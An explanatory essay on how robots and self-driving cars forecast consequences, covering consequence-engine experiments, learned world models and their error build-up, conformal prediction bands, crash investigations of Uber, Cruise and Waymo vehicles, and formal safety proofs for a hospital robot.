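Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots in a 2.2 m by 1.8 m arena. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for a person. The 60 cm square hole in the floor existed only in software. A had the hole's position from the start, but H could not detect it and drove straight towards it. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of both robots, and a laptop ran the simulation because A's computer was not powerful enough.

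Every half second, the consequence engine repeated the same loop:

1. It copied the current positions and headings of A and H into the simulation.
2. For each of about 30 points that A could drive to, it simulated the next 10 seconds, assuming that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed.
3. It scored how dangerous each outcome was for A and for H.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise A took the action that was least dangerous for H.

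The simulation ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing covered 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions of 10 seconds each.

The paper illustrates the rule with four actions, each of which gives both robots a score from 0 (safe) to 10 (falling into the hole). If A turns left or stands still, A scores 0 but H scores 10. If A goes straight on, both fall in. If A turns right, the robots collide at low speed and each scores 4. The rule selects the collision because no other action keeps H out of the hole.

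When A was alone, it always drove around the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A cut across its path, and H's collision avoidance turned it away. A saved H in every run, but the paper does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how often the method might fail.

The team then added a second stand-in, H2, which was also heading for the hole. Winfield reports the results of 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Robot A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%).

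A had enough time to save at least one robot. In the 14 failures, it set off towards one, switched to the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The consequence engine correctly predicted that both robots were about to reach the hole, but it started afresh every half second and kept no record of its earlier choice. A rule to stick with the first choice would probably have prevented most of these failures. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought the choice was a matter for ethics, not engineering. In the successful runs, small differences in starting positions and times happened to break the tie.

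The simulation was also very limited. The team had programmed the simulated world in advance, so A could not have responded to a second hole. H did not travel in a perfectly straight line, but this mattered little because A corrected its forecast twice a second.

### Acting well on a poor forecast

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues report similar experiments with two small humanoid robots. One again stood in for a person and walked towards an object that the team had labelled dangerous. The other made a new forecast about once a second. It assumed that the "person" was walking in a straight line to whichever object lay nearest that line. If this object was the dangerous one, the robot simulated walking to three points on the person's path, as well as to the two objects in the arena.

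Because the simulated walking times were inaccurate, the robot met the person from the side instead of standing in the way. It still prevented the harm, because it kept updating its plan as it walked. The team then added a rule that favoured meeting points where the robot would arrive early and have to wait. With this rule, the robot got into the person's path in time, even though the simulation was no more accurate. The paper describes a single demonstration of each of its five set-ups, so it gives no failure rate.

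Bremner and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that checks every state a system can reach, to prove that the robot's decision rules always respect the order of Asimov's laws. For three possible actions, each proof took 64 to 76 hours. The proofs cover every combination of forecasts the decision rules might receive, but they do not show that the forecasts are right. The team accepts that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world "always does the right thing", and claims only to prove that the robot acts for the right reasons.

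### How a robot learns a world model

Programmers wrote both of these simulations by hand, which is practical for a few robots on a flat floor. It is much harder to write down how a bag sags or a cup slips out of a gripper. Many newer robots therefore use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of an action.

The training data are recordings of what a robot observed, what it did and what it observed next. The network predicts the next observation from the earlier observation and the action. A training program compares this prediction with the recording and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many recordings.

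Some teams start with a network that has already learned from ordinary video. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used Veo 2, which generates video from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The team trained Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a list of planned arm positions, and predicts the images that the cameras will record next.

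### How prediction errors build up

A world model predicts further ahead by treating its own prediction as the next observation and predicting again, so any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input for the second.

If each prediction step adds a new error of 1 mm and earlier errors stay the same size, the total after 100 steps is at most 10 cm. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total can reach 2.6 m. Chaotic motion enlarges errors too, but a learned model adds new ones at every step. Its predictions can drift into situations unlike any in its training data, where the model is least reliable.

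*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests a model of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The model was trained to predict 32 steps ahead, and over those steps its typical error in each joint angle was at most 0.03 radians, or less than 2 degrees. Its predictions soon became inaccurate after that, and by step 96 they showed the robot collapsed when the recorded robot had not. A version whose training took the model's uncertainty into account had an error of only about 0.08 radians, or less than 5 degrees, after 160 steps. A model's accuracy over a short horizon is therefore not a reliable indicator of its accuracy over a longer one, and the training method makes a large difference.

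*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes several ways to reduce the build-up of errors and concludes that none eliminates it. One is to return regularly to real observations, as the consequence engine did every half second, which limits the errors that build up inside a model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes these from errors that build up in the world. When a robot acts on a bad forecast, it changes its real situation, and new observations cannot always undo that change.

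Some errors occur before the model starts predicting. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how a model given an image of an unfamiliar maze may reconstruct it with the walls of a maze from its training data. All its later predictions are then about the wrong maze. The paper also finds that predictions drift from the real scene most often in situations that the training data cover poorly.

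### Predicted and actual success rates

The Gemini Robotics Team compared its model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The team tested eight versions of the robot's control software, known as policies, on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. Each prediction was an 8-second generated video, which people watched to judge whether the robot had succeeded. For tasks similar to those in the training data, the model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

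The team then changed the scenes. It covered the table with a coloured cloth, added small or large soft toys, or told the robot to handle a new object. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and extra toys the least. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising straight line. The predicted rates were again too low. With small objects, the model sometimes predicted impossible events, such as an object appearing from nowhere.

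*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.983. For each of six policies, its world model received the first image and the robot's actions from 90 real sessions. GPT-5, a language model, then judged from the predicted videos whether the robot had succeeded.

These results are useful to developers who want to compare policies without running thousands of real trials. But a high correlation between predicted and actual average success rates does not show that individual forecasts are right, and a robot deciding whether to lift a particular cup needs the individual forecast. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions and the world model predicts success only in the other 45, the predicted success rate is exactly right even though every forecast is wrong.

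A correlation can also hide a consistent bias. If every predicted rate were half the actual one, the correlation would still be perfect. The Gemini team's model made tasks look too hard, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look too easy.

### Failures that look like successes

For safety, the most important forecasts are those for actions that will fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They altered action sequences that had worked, for example by changing the tilt of the wrist, and ran them on the arm. They then compared the model's predictions with the recorded successes and failures. For 65 of 71 sequences that failed on the arm, the prediction looked more like the success.

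That measure somewhat overstates the problem. Three people judged 15 of the model's predictions for failing sequences and classified 8 as successes, while the automatic measure classified 13 as successes. Still, a model that predicts success for about half of failing sequences is of little use for avoiding failures.

In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robotic world models, a model was told that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the video it generated showed a clean lift. The likely reason is that robots learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Xu and colleagues help explain this by proving that if the training recordings contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit them as well as one that uses it, however many such recordings there are. For example, if the gripper stays closed in every recording of a robot carrying a cup,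 the model can learn that the cup arrives safely without learning that opening the gripper would drop it.

Training on recordings of failures helped the model predict failure. Xu and colleagues further trained one copy of the model on successful demonstrations alone, and other copies on the same demonstrations plus 90 failures and 24 altered sequences that had still succeeded. They then tested the models on 30 failing sequences from demonstrations kept out of training. The first copy's prediction looked like a success in 27 cases, compared with 10 after training with the added recordings. But training on failures with a cup brought little improvement when the arm had to pick up a cube.

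Tests in simulation showed a similar pattern. In the group of tasks that supplied the extra failures, the share of failing sequences that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. In two groups that supplied no failures, it fell less, from 64% to 48% and from 54% to 37%. In a fourth group, the share was 2.5% both before and after, because the model rated nearly every sequence as a failure, including 99% of the successful ones.

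When a robot uses a world model to choose the action with the best forecast, the error rate for the chosen action can be far higher than the model's average. Suppose all 30 actions the robot considers would fail, and the model wrongly predicts success for 5% of failing actions. If these errors are independent, there is a 79% chance that the model predicts success for at least one of the 30, and the robot will choose such an action. When Xu and colleagues had a robot use the retrained model's forecasts to choose the best of several candidate actions, they found no statistically clear benefit.

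### Putting an error band around a forecast

Engineers who can't make a forecast accurate can still measure how wrong it tends to be. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a range around the next forecast, with a guaranteed probability that the range contains the actual outcome.

Suppose a hospital robot has forecast 99 times where a person would be two seconds later, and recorded the error each time. The engineer sorts these errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.6 m. The robot then draws a circle of radius 0.6 m around its next forecast. The person will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 95%.

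The proof is a counting argument. The 99 past errors and the next error, still unknown, make 100. If the next case is no different in kind from the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The error falls within the band if it is among the 95 smallest, so the chance of that is 95%. In general, for K past errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the engineer multiplies K + 1 by 1 − δ, rounds up, and takes the past error with that rank. A 95% band needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of past errors.

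This works for any forecaster, including a neural network that nobody understands, and for errors that follow any statistical pattern. A bad forecaster gets a wide band. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with 49,787 recorded paths of real vehicles in Boston and Singapore. The forecaster assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and direction, much as the consequence engine assumed about H. Half of its forecasts for six seconds ahead were wrong by more than 9.4 m. With 1,000 past errors and a target of 90%, the band had a radius of 24 m and contained the vehicle's actual position 90.1% of the time. A car that kept 24 m away from every forecast position could hardly drive in a city. For forecasts half a second ahead, a radius of about 1 m was enough.

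The 90% coverage is also an average over many possible lists of past errors. When the researchers drew 1,000 different lists, only 55% of the resulting bands reached 90% coverage. A radius of 26 to 27 m reached 90% for almost every list.

A robot also has to avoid people throughout the forecast, not just at its end. If a separate band contains a person's position 90% of the time at each of 12 moments, the misses could fall on different occasions, so the person might stay within all 12 bands less than 90% of the time. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) solve this by scaling the errors so that near and distant forecasts are comparable, then recording only the largest error on each occasion. A band based on these largest errors covers the whole path at once.

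### When new cases differ from past ones

The counting proof assumes that the next case resembles the past ones, so that its error is equally likely to have any rank. If it doesn't, the band can miss more often than intended. When the researchers used past errors from vehicles driving straight ahead and tested the band on turning vehicles, it contained the actual position only 66.9% of the time instead of 90%. Using past errors from Boston and new cases from Singapore made almost no difference, because vehicles in the two cities depart from a straight path by similar amounts.

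In another test on the same collection of driving data, a change of conditions made the band too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) based the band on past errors in slow traffic and tested it on fast traffic. Coverage rose to 99.8%, since fast vehicles mostly drive straight and are easier to predict. The paper treats this as evidence that the method is robust to changes in speed. But if slow traffic is harder to predict, a band based on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for it. A robot in a new place may be unable to determine whether conditions have become easier or harder to predict.

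Engineers can widen the band to allow for such changes, but they must specify in advance how different the new cases may be. For the turning vehicles, a radius of about 30 m restored 90% coverage. Engineers can also collect new errors on site. The zonotope paper did this for pedestrians in five scenes that its forecaster had not trained on, and average coverage was 90.9%. This is a practical way to introduce a robot to a new ward, provided the robot can operate safely while it collects the errors.

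Rahaman and colleagues instead have the robot measure something that affects how people move, such as how crowded the area is. A generative model then produces artificial examples for that level of crowding, and the robot computes its band from these, adding a margin for the model's errors. They tested the method in a simulator. It can adjust only to changes that the measured quantity reflects, so it could still fail if a fire alarm made a crowd move unusually.

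*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's behaviour is unusual enough to raise an alarm. The method's guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the alarm threshold. The paper warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot all weaken the guarantee, and these can occur even in a familiar building. Because the threshold comes only from successful runs, the guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures.

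### What a set of trials can establish

Trials like these can measure average accuracy quite precisely for the tasks and conditions tested. They can also show that a forecaster is good enough for a particular use, such as ranking policies or stopping for people based on predictions two seconds ahead. To show that a robot foresees every circumstance, they would have to rule out events that never occurred during the trials.

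Suppose a fault did not appear in 1,600 independent trials. If its true rate were 1 in 530, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. At that rate, a hospital robot that made 100 trips a day would meet the fault about once every five days. More trials would lower this upper limit on the fault rate, but no finite number would bring it to zero. The calculation also applies only to circumstances that the trials sampled. The Gemini team's altered scenes, like the hazard scenes of Chang and colleagues, contained only changes that somebody had thought of.

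An average can also hide which cases the errors occur in. If one person in 20 turns suddenly in front of the robot, a 95% band can contain the position of everyone else and miss every person who turns. The band would meet its guarantee but fail in the encounters most likely to end in a collision. An engineer can calculate a separate band for people who turn, but only after identifying them as a separate group and recording enough examples.

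## Accident reports and driving records

On public roads, self-driving cars meet circumstances that no tester thought to include. When one crashes, investigators can often see from its recorded data what its software was forecasting at each moment, and work out which task of foresight failed: calculating consequences, forecasting what comes next, or listing the circumstances that matter.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

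On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a second-by-second record of what the software did.

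The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It forecast an object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. If the classification changed, the software discarded the history. That left only one position, which gives no speed or direction, so the software usually forecast that the object would stay where it was.

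| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
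| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Once the software had classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. It did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software then held off braking for one second, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

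A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. It was still more than 45 m away, travelling at about 20 m/s. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed about 42 m to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Even the crude assumption in Winfield's consequence engine, that a person keeps moving in a straight line, would probably have been enough to predict that she would be in the car's lane.

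This failure was mainly a bad forecast, made by software that had discarded the data it needed. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and this omission contributed. The qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything that could go wrong, hardly excuses the omission, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone instead of the road. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. The company told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before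 the impact (Fortune, 2019). The flaw was evidently repairable, although this was an easy test because engineers had already studied the crash.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

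Depending on the kind of collision, Cruise's software was meant either to keep the car where it was or to move it out of traffic to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The software wrongly identified this collision as a side impact.

To identify the collision, the software relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. But the pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its laser scanners, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the impact but did not classify or track them.

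The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff had connected to it. It stopped the second time because a wheel was slipping against the woman's body. The software had still not recognised that anyone was there. Without the slipping, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

The software therefore applied a reasonable rule to a wrong description of the current situation. No forecast of the road ahead could have corrected this error, because the forecast would have started from the same description. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so the parts apparently worked as designed, but the design did not deal properly with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian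 low on the ground.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is in dispute. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points out that 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's own forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. He also notes that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent the braking command about half a second after she entered. This second criticism is hard to answer because braking in time required only a quick reaction and no prediction of the first collision.

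### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect.

Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo's engineers had listed this situation and written rules for it, but a bad prediction of intentions brought two of those rules into conflict, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

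Waymo installed a correction in every affected car by 17 November, but the violations continued. The NTSB describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. A cautious forecaster should wait and ask when unsure, as the car did, but this safeguard failed because the assistant's answer was wrong.

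In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the work was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### A power cut, a flood and roadworks

A power cut in December 2025 disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

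A small imbalance can cause such a backlog. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 1,200 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. Waymo had listed dark signals among the situations its cars might meet, and had handled smaller power cuts, but had not prepared adequately for thousands of dark signals on one day. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which is difficult to sort out if the system treats each car separately. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

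On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Like R1 in Dennett's story, the software detected the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather where fast roads might flood. This reduces how often the cars need a good forecast but does not improve the forecasts.

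Roadworks caused both kinds of error. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise closed freeway ramps and drove past the signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these seven cases to software that did not recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

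In a more serious case, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and is still examining whether the car was cautious enough given how close it was to a school.

### Whether undecidability played a part

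None of the failures that investigators or companies have explained shows any sign of undecidability. The software reached an answer each time, but the answer was wrong because of discarded data, a misidentified collision or a badly ranked rule. During the power cut, the cars were waiting for people to reply.

When Uber and Waymo checked their software before release, the obstacle was the number of possible scenes, not undecidability. No algorithm can find the faults in every possible program, but each company had to check only one, and the dangerous behaviour took only seconds to appear. A test with a person crossing away from a crosswalk, or with a bus that stayed put for a minute, could have exposed the fault. There were far too many scenes to test them all, so somebody had to choose the right ones.

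### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual failures do not show whether a fleet is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. In the most detailed comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because such crashes are rare, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

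The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and counted them regardless of fault. The human figures came from police records in the same cities, adjusted for where the cars drove. For minor injuries, the team also allowed for crashes not reported to the police.

The results are good evidence that these cars had fewer serious crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operated. However, the comparison excluded freeways, so it doesn't cover the closed lanes. The average also includes drunk or exhausted drivers, so an alert driver would be a harder standard to beat.

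Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to hurt anyone. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the first school-bus fault from 25 September to 14 November 2025, but no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* puts the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even when no collision follows, because the car could hit a child who steps out.

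The records also depend on what companies disclose. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with a California regulator. The law firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials the day after the accident. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole accident, but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly.

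### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a robot with a true failure rate of p completes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trips without a failure, this upper limit is about one failure in 1,000 trips.

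Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause nearly a hundred deaths.

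Waymo's figures cover 127 million miles, which is too few to settle much about deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 25% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Serious injuries are more common, so the comparisons use them.

The rule also holds only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and the software already included the rule about priority vehicles. The fault appeared only with the August release, so none of those miles could have revealed it. At 2 million miles a week, a company would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles, and would probably replace the software many times before then. It might never finish if it restarted the count after every release, but to keep the old miles it would have to show that the changes did not matter.

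The miles are also not fully independent. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on one day ran the same generation of software, so a fleet can go a long time without trouble and then fail several times at once.

Some questions are much easier to answer by counting encounters instead of miles. To show that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, a company needs 30,000 encounters without a wrongful pass. Many of these could take place on a test track. Ordinary driving would take far longer to produce them, because most miles contain no school bus. But the company can test this way only for hazards it has already identified.

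### Estimating how often something new turns up

The Good–Turing estimate can be applied to hazards nobody has identified. It uses the types of hazard that have appeared exactly once so far. The method grew out of Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a hospital robot records 10,000 encounters and its engineers sort them into types, such as "bed", "wheelchair" and "cleaning trolley". If 120 of the types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. This is the share of recorded encounters that would have been of a new type to a robot that had seen only the other 9,999.

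A robot with 500 encounters a day should then meet about six new types the next day. Engineers could use the 1.2% as the starting probability of a catch-all explanation, "something else", instead of guessing it. The percentage should fall as the records grow, and if it doesn't, the robot is probably not ready to work without supervision.

The estimate covers only conditions like those in the records, and it doesn't indicate how dangerous the new types will be. It also leaves out anything the robot fails to detect, such as an oxygen tube that its scanner cannot distinguish from bare floor.

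Whether an accident counts as new also depends on how finely the engineers divide accidents into types. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing how to track a pedestrian through a collision like the one in San Francisco. In August 2026, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Both collisions fit the type "another car knocks a person into a robotaxi", but engineers with a separate type for each direction of traffic would have counted the Dallas collision as new.

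## Proofs about particular robots and what safety rules require

A proof can cover every situation that fits a model, including many that nobody has imagined, while driving records cover only the situations that a fleet has already met. No method works for every robot, but a manufacturer can choose its robot's speed and brakes, and the exact property to prove, so that a proof exists.

### Replacing a forecast with a speed limit

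Suppose a hospital robot drives at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 0.2 m before the brakes act. Braking then takes 2/4 = 0.5 seconds and covers 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m, so the robot stops within 0.7 m and 0.6 seconds. If nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s, a person can cover at most 1.2 m in that time. A clear distance of 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 m is therefore enough for the robot to stop before contact.

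The calculation is the same whether the person intends to pass, turn back or walk straight into the robot. It relies only on a limit to how fast people move. Because the robot does not forecast what the person will do, the calculation works even against Scriven's contrary agent, who tries to defeat every forecast.

The calculation shows only that the robot will not be moving if it and a person touch. This guarantee is narrower than "never harm anyone", because a person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

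### Invariants

An engineer can use an invariant to show that the robot is safe for a whole shift, not just for one stop. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every step the model allows.

"The robot is not touching anyone" will not do. A robot driving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1 cm satisfies it and is about to hit someone. The condition has to take account of speed. Let d be the gap in metres and v the robot's speed in metres per second. A robot that brakes at once needs v²/8 metres to stop and takes v/4 seconds, during which a person can cover v/2 metres. A suitable invariant is:

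The robot is standing still, or d ≥ v²/8 + v/2.

At 2 m/s, the required gap is 1.5 m. Suppose the 0.1-second reaction time is the wait between two scanner readings. Under the control rule, if a reading shows a gap of at least 1.9 m, the robot may drive at any speed up to 2 m/s until the next reading. Otherwise it brakes or stays where it is.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, use a standard proof rule with three conditions, and the hospital robot meets all of them:

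1. The invariant holds at the start. The robot begins at rest.
2. The invariant implies safety. If the robot is moving, v is above zero, so the gap is too.
3. One more round of the control loop preserves the invariant. If the gap is at least 1.9 m, it shrinks by at most 0.4 m before the next reading, which leaves the 1.5 m that the top speed requires. If the robot brakes, the gap closes at no more than v + 2 metres per second, and the required gap shrinks at exactly that rate.

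Together, these conditions cover any number of rounds, so the proof has no time limit.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe robot, and Bohrer and colleagues had to find theirs by hand. They modelled a ground robot that follows curved paths while speeding up and slowing down, and proved that it always meets the speed limits when it reaches each waypoint. One natural candidate for part of the invariant failed the third condition, so they had to generalise it. The safety proof took 279 interventions by a person and 53,883 automatic steps. The finished proof runs in 23 seconds, and it applies to a family of robots because the braking power, reaction time and tolerance appear in it as symbols instead of numbers.

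### Reachable sets

An engineer can also compute the states that the robot and its surroundings could reach within a given time. The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so the software computes a larger one, called an over-approximation, which must contain every state the model can reach in that time. The proof requires that this larger set contain no unsafe state. If it does contain one, the robot may still be safe, because the model may be unable to reach that state.

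For the hospital robot, a disc of radius 1.2 m around a person contains everywhere that person could be 0.6 seconds later. The disc is larger than it needs to be, since nobody can reverse direction instantly at full speed, but the error is on the safe side. If the robot drives for another 0.1 seconds and then brakes, it stays within a strip 0.7 m long.

Now suppose the person is standing 1.5 m to one side of the strip. The 1.9 m rule would make the robot brake, but the disc does not touch the strip, so the robot can safely drive on until the next reading and then repeat the calculation. If the new calculation fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre it has already checked. Reachable sets can therefore make a robot less cautious than a single distance does, but they require more computing. Bohrer and colleagues add that reachable sets usually need less human help than proofs with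 invariants, which can cover unlimited time and space.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safe set of states into a rule for choosing commands. The designer picks a function h that is zero or positive in the states where the robot should stay and negative elsewhere. According to Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, h qualifies if, in every relevant state, the robot has at least one command that achieves

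dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so it must not fall any further. Well inside the set, h may fall, but only at a limited rate. If the controller always chooses a command that meets the condition, and its commands do not jump about too abruptly, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the hospital robot, h can be d − v²/8 − v/2, the amount by which the gap exceeds the required one. Full braking stops h from falling even if a person approaches at 2 m/s, so a moving robot always has a permitted command. If α(h) is 2h, a robot moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed when the gap is 3.5 m, must brake at 2 m/s² or more when it is 2.5 m, and must brake fully when it is 1.5 m. The robot therefore slows gradually instead of braking hard at one fixed distance. These figures assume that the controller acts continuously,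 and one that acts ten times a second needs slightly more room.

If a robot could brake arbitrarily hard, many more functions would qualify, so a designer who forgot the limit on its brakes could end up with a rule that the real robot cannot follow.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues illustrate the method with adaptive cruise control, which is meant to hold a car at a set speed but must keep it far enough behind the car ahead. An optimiser has to satisfy the distance rule but can depart from the set speed, so the car slows down whenever the two conflict.

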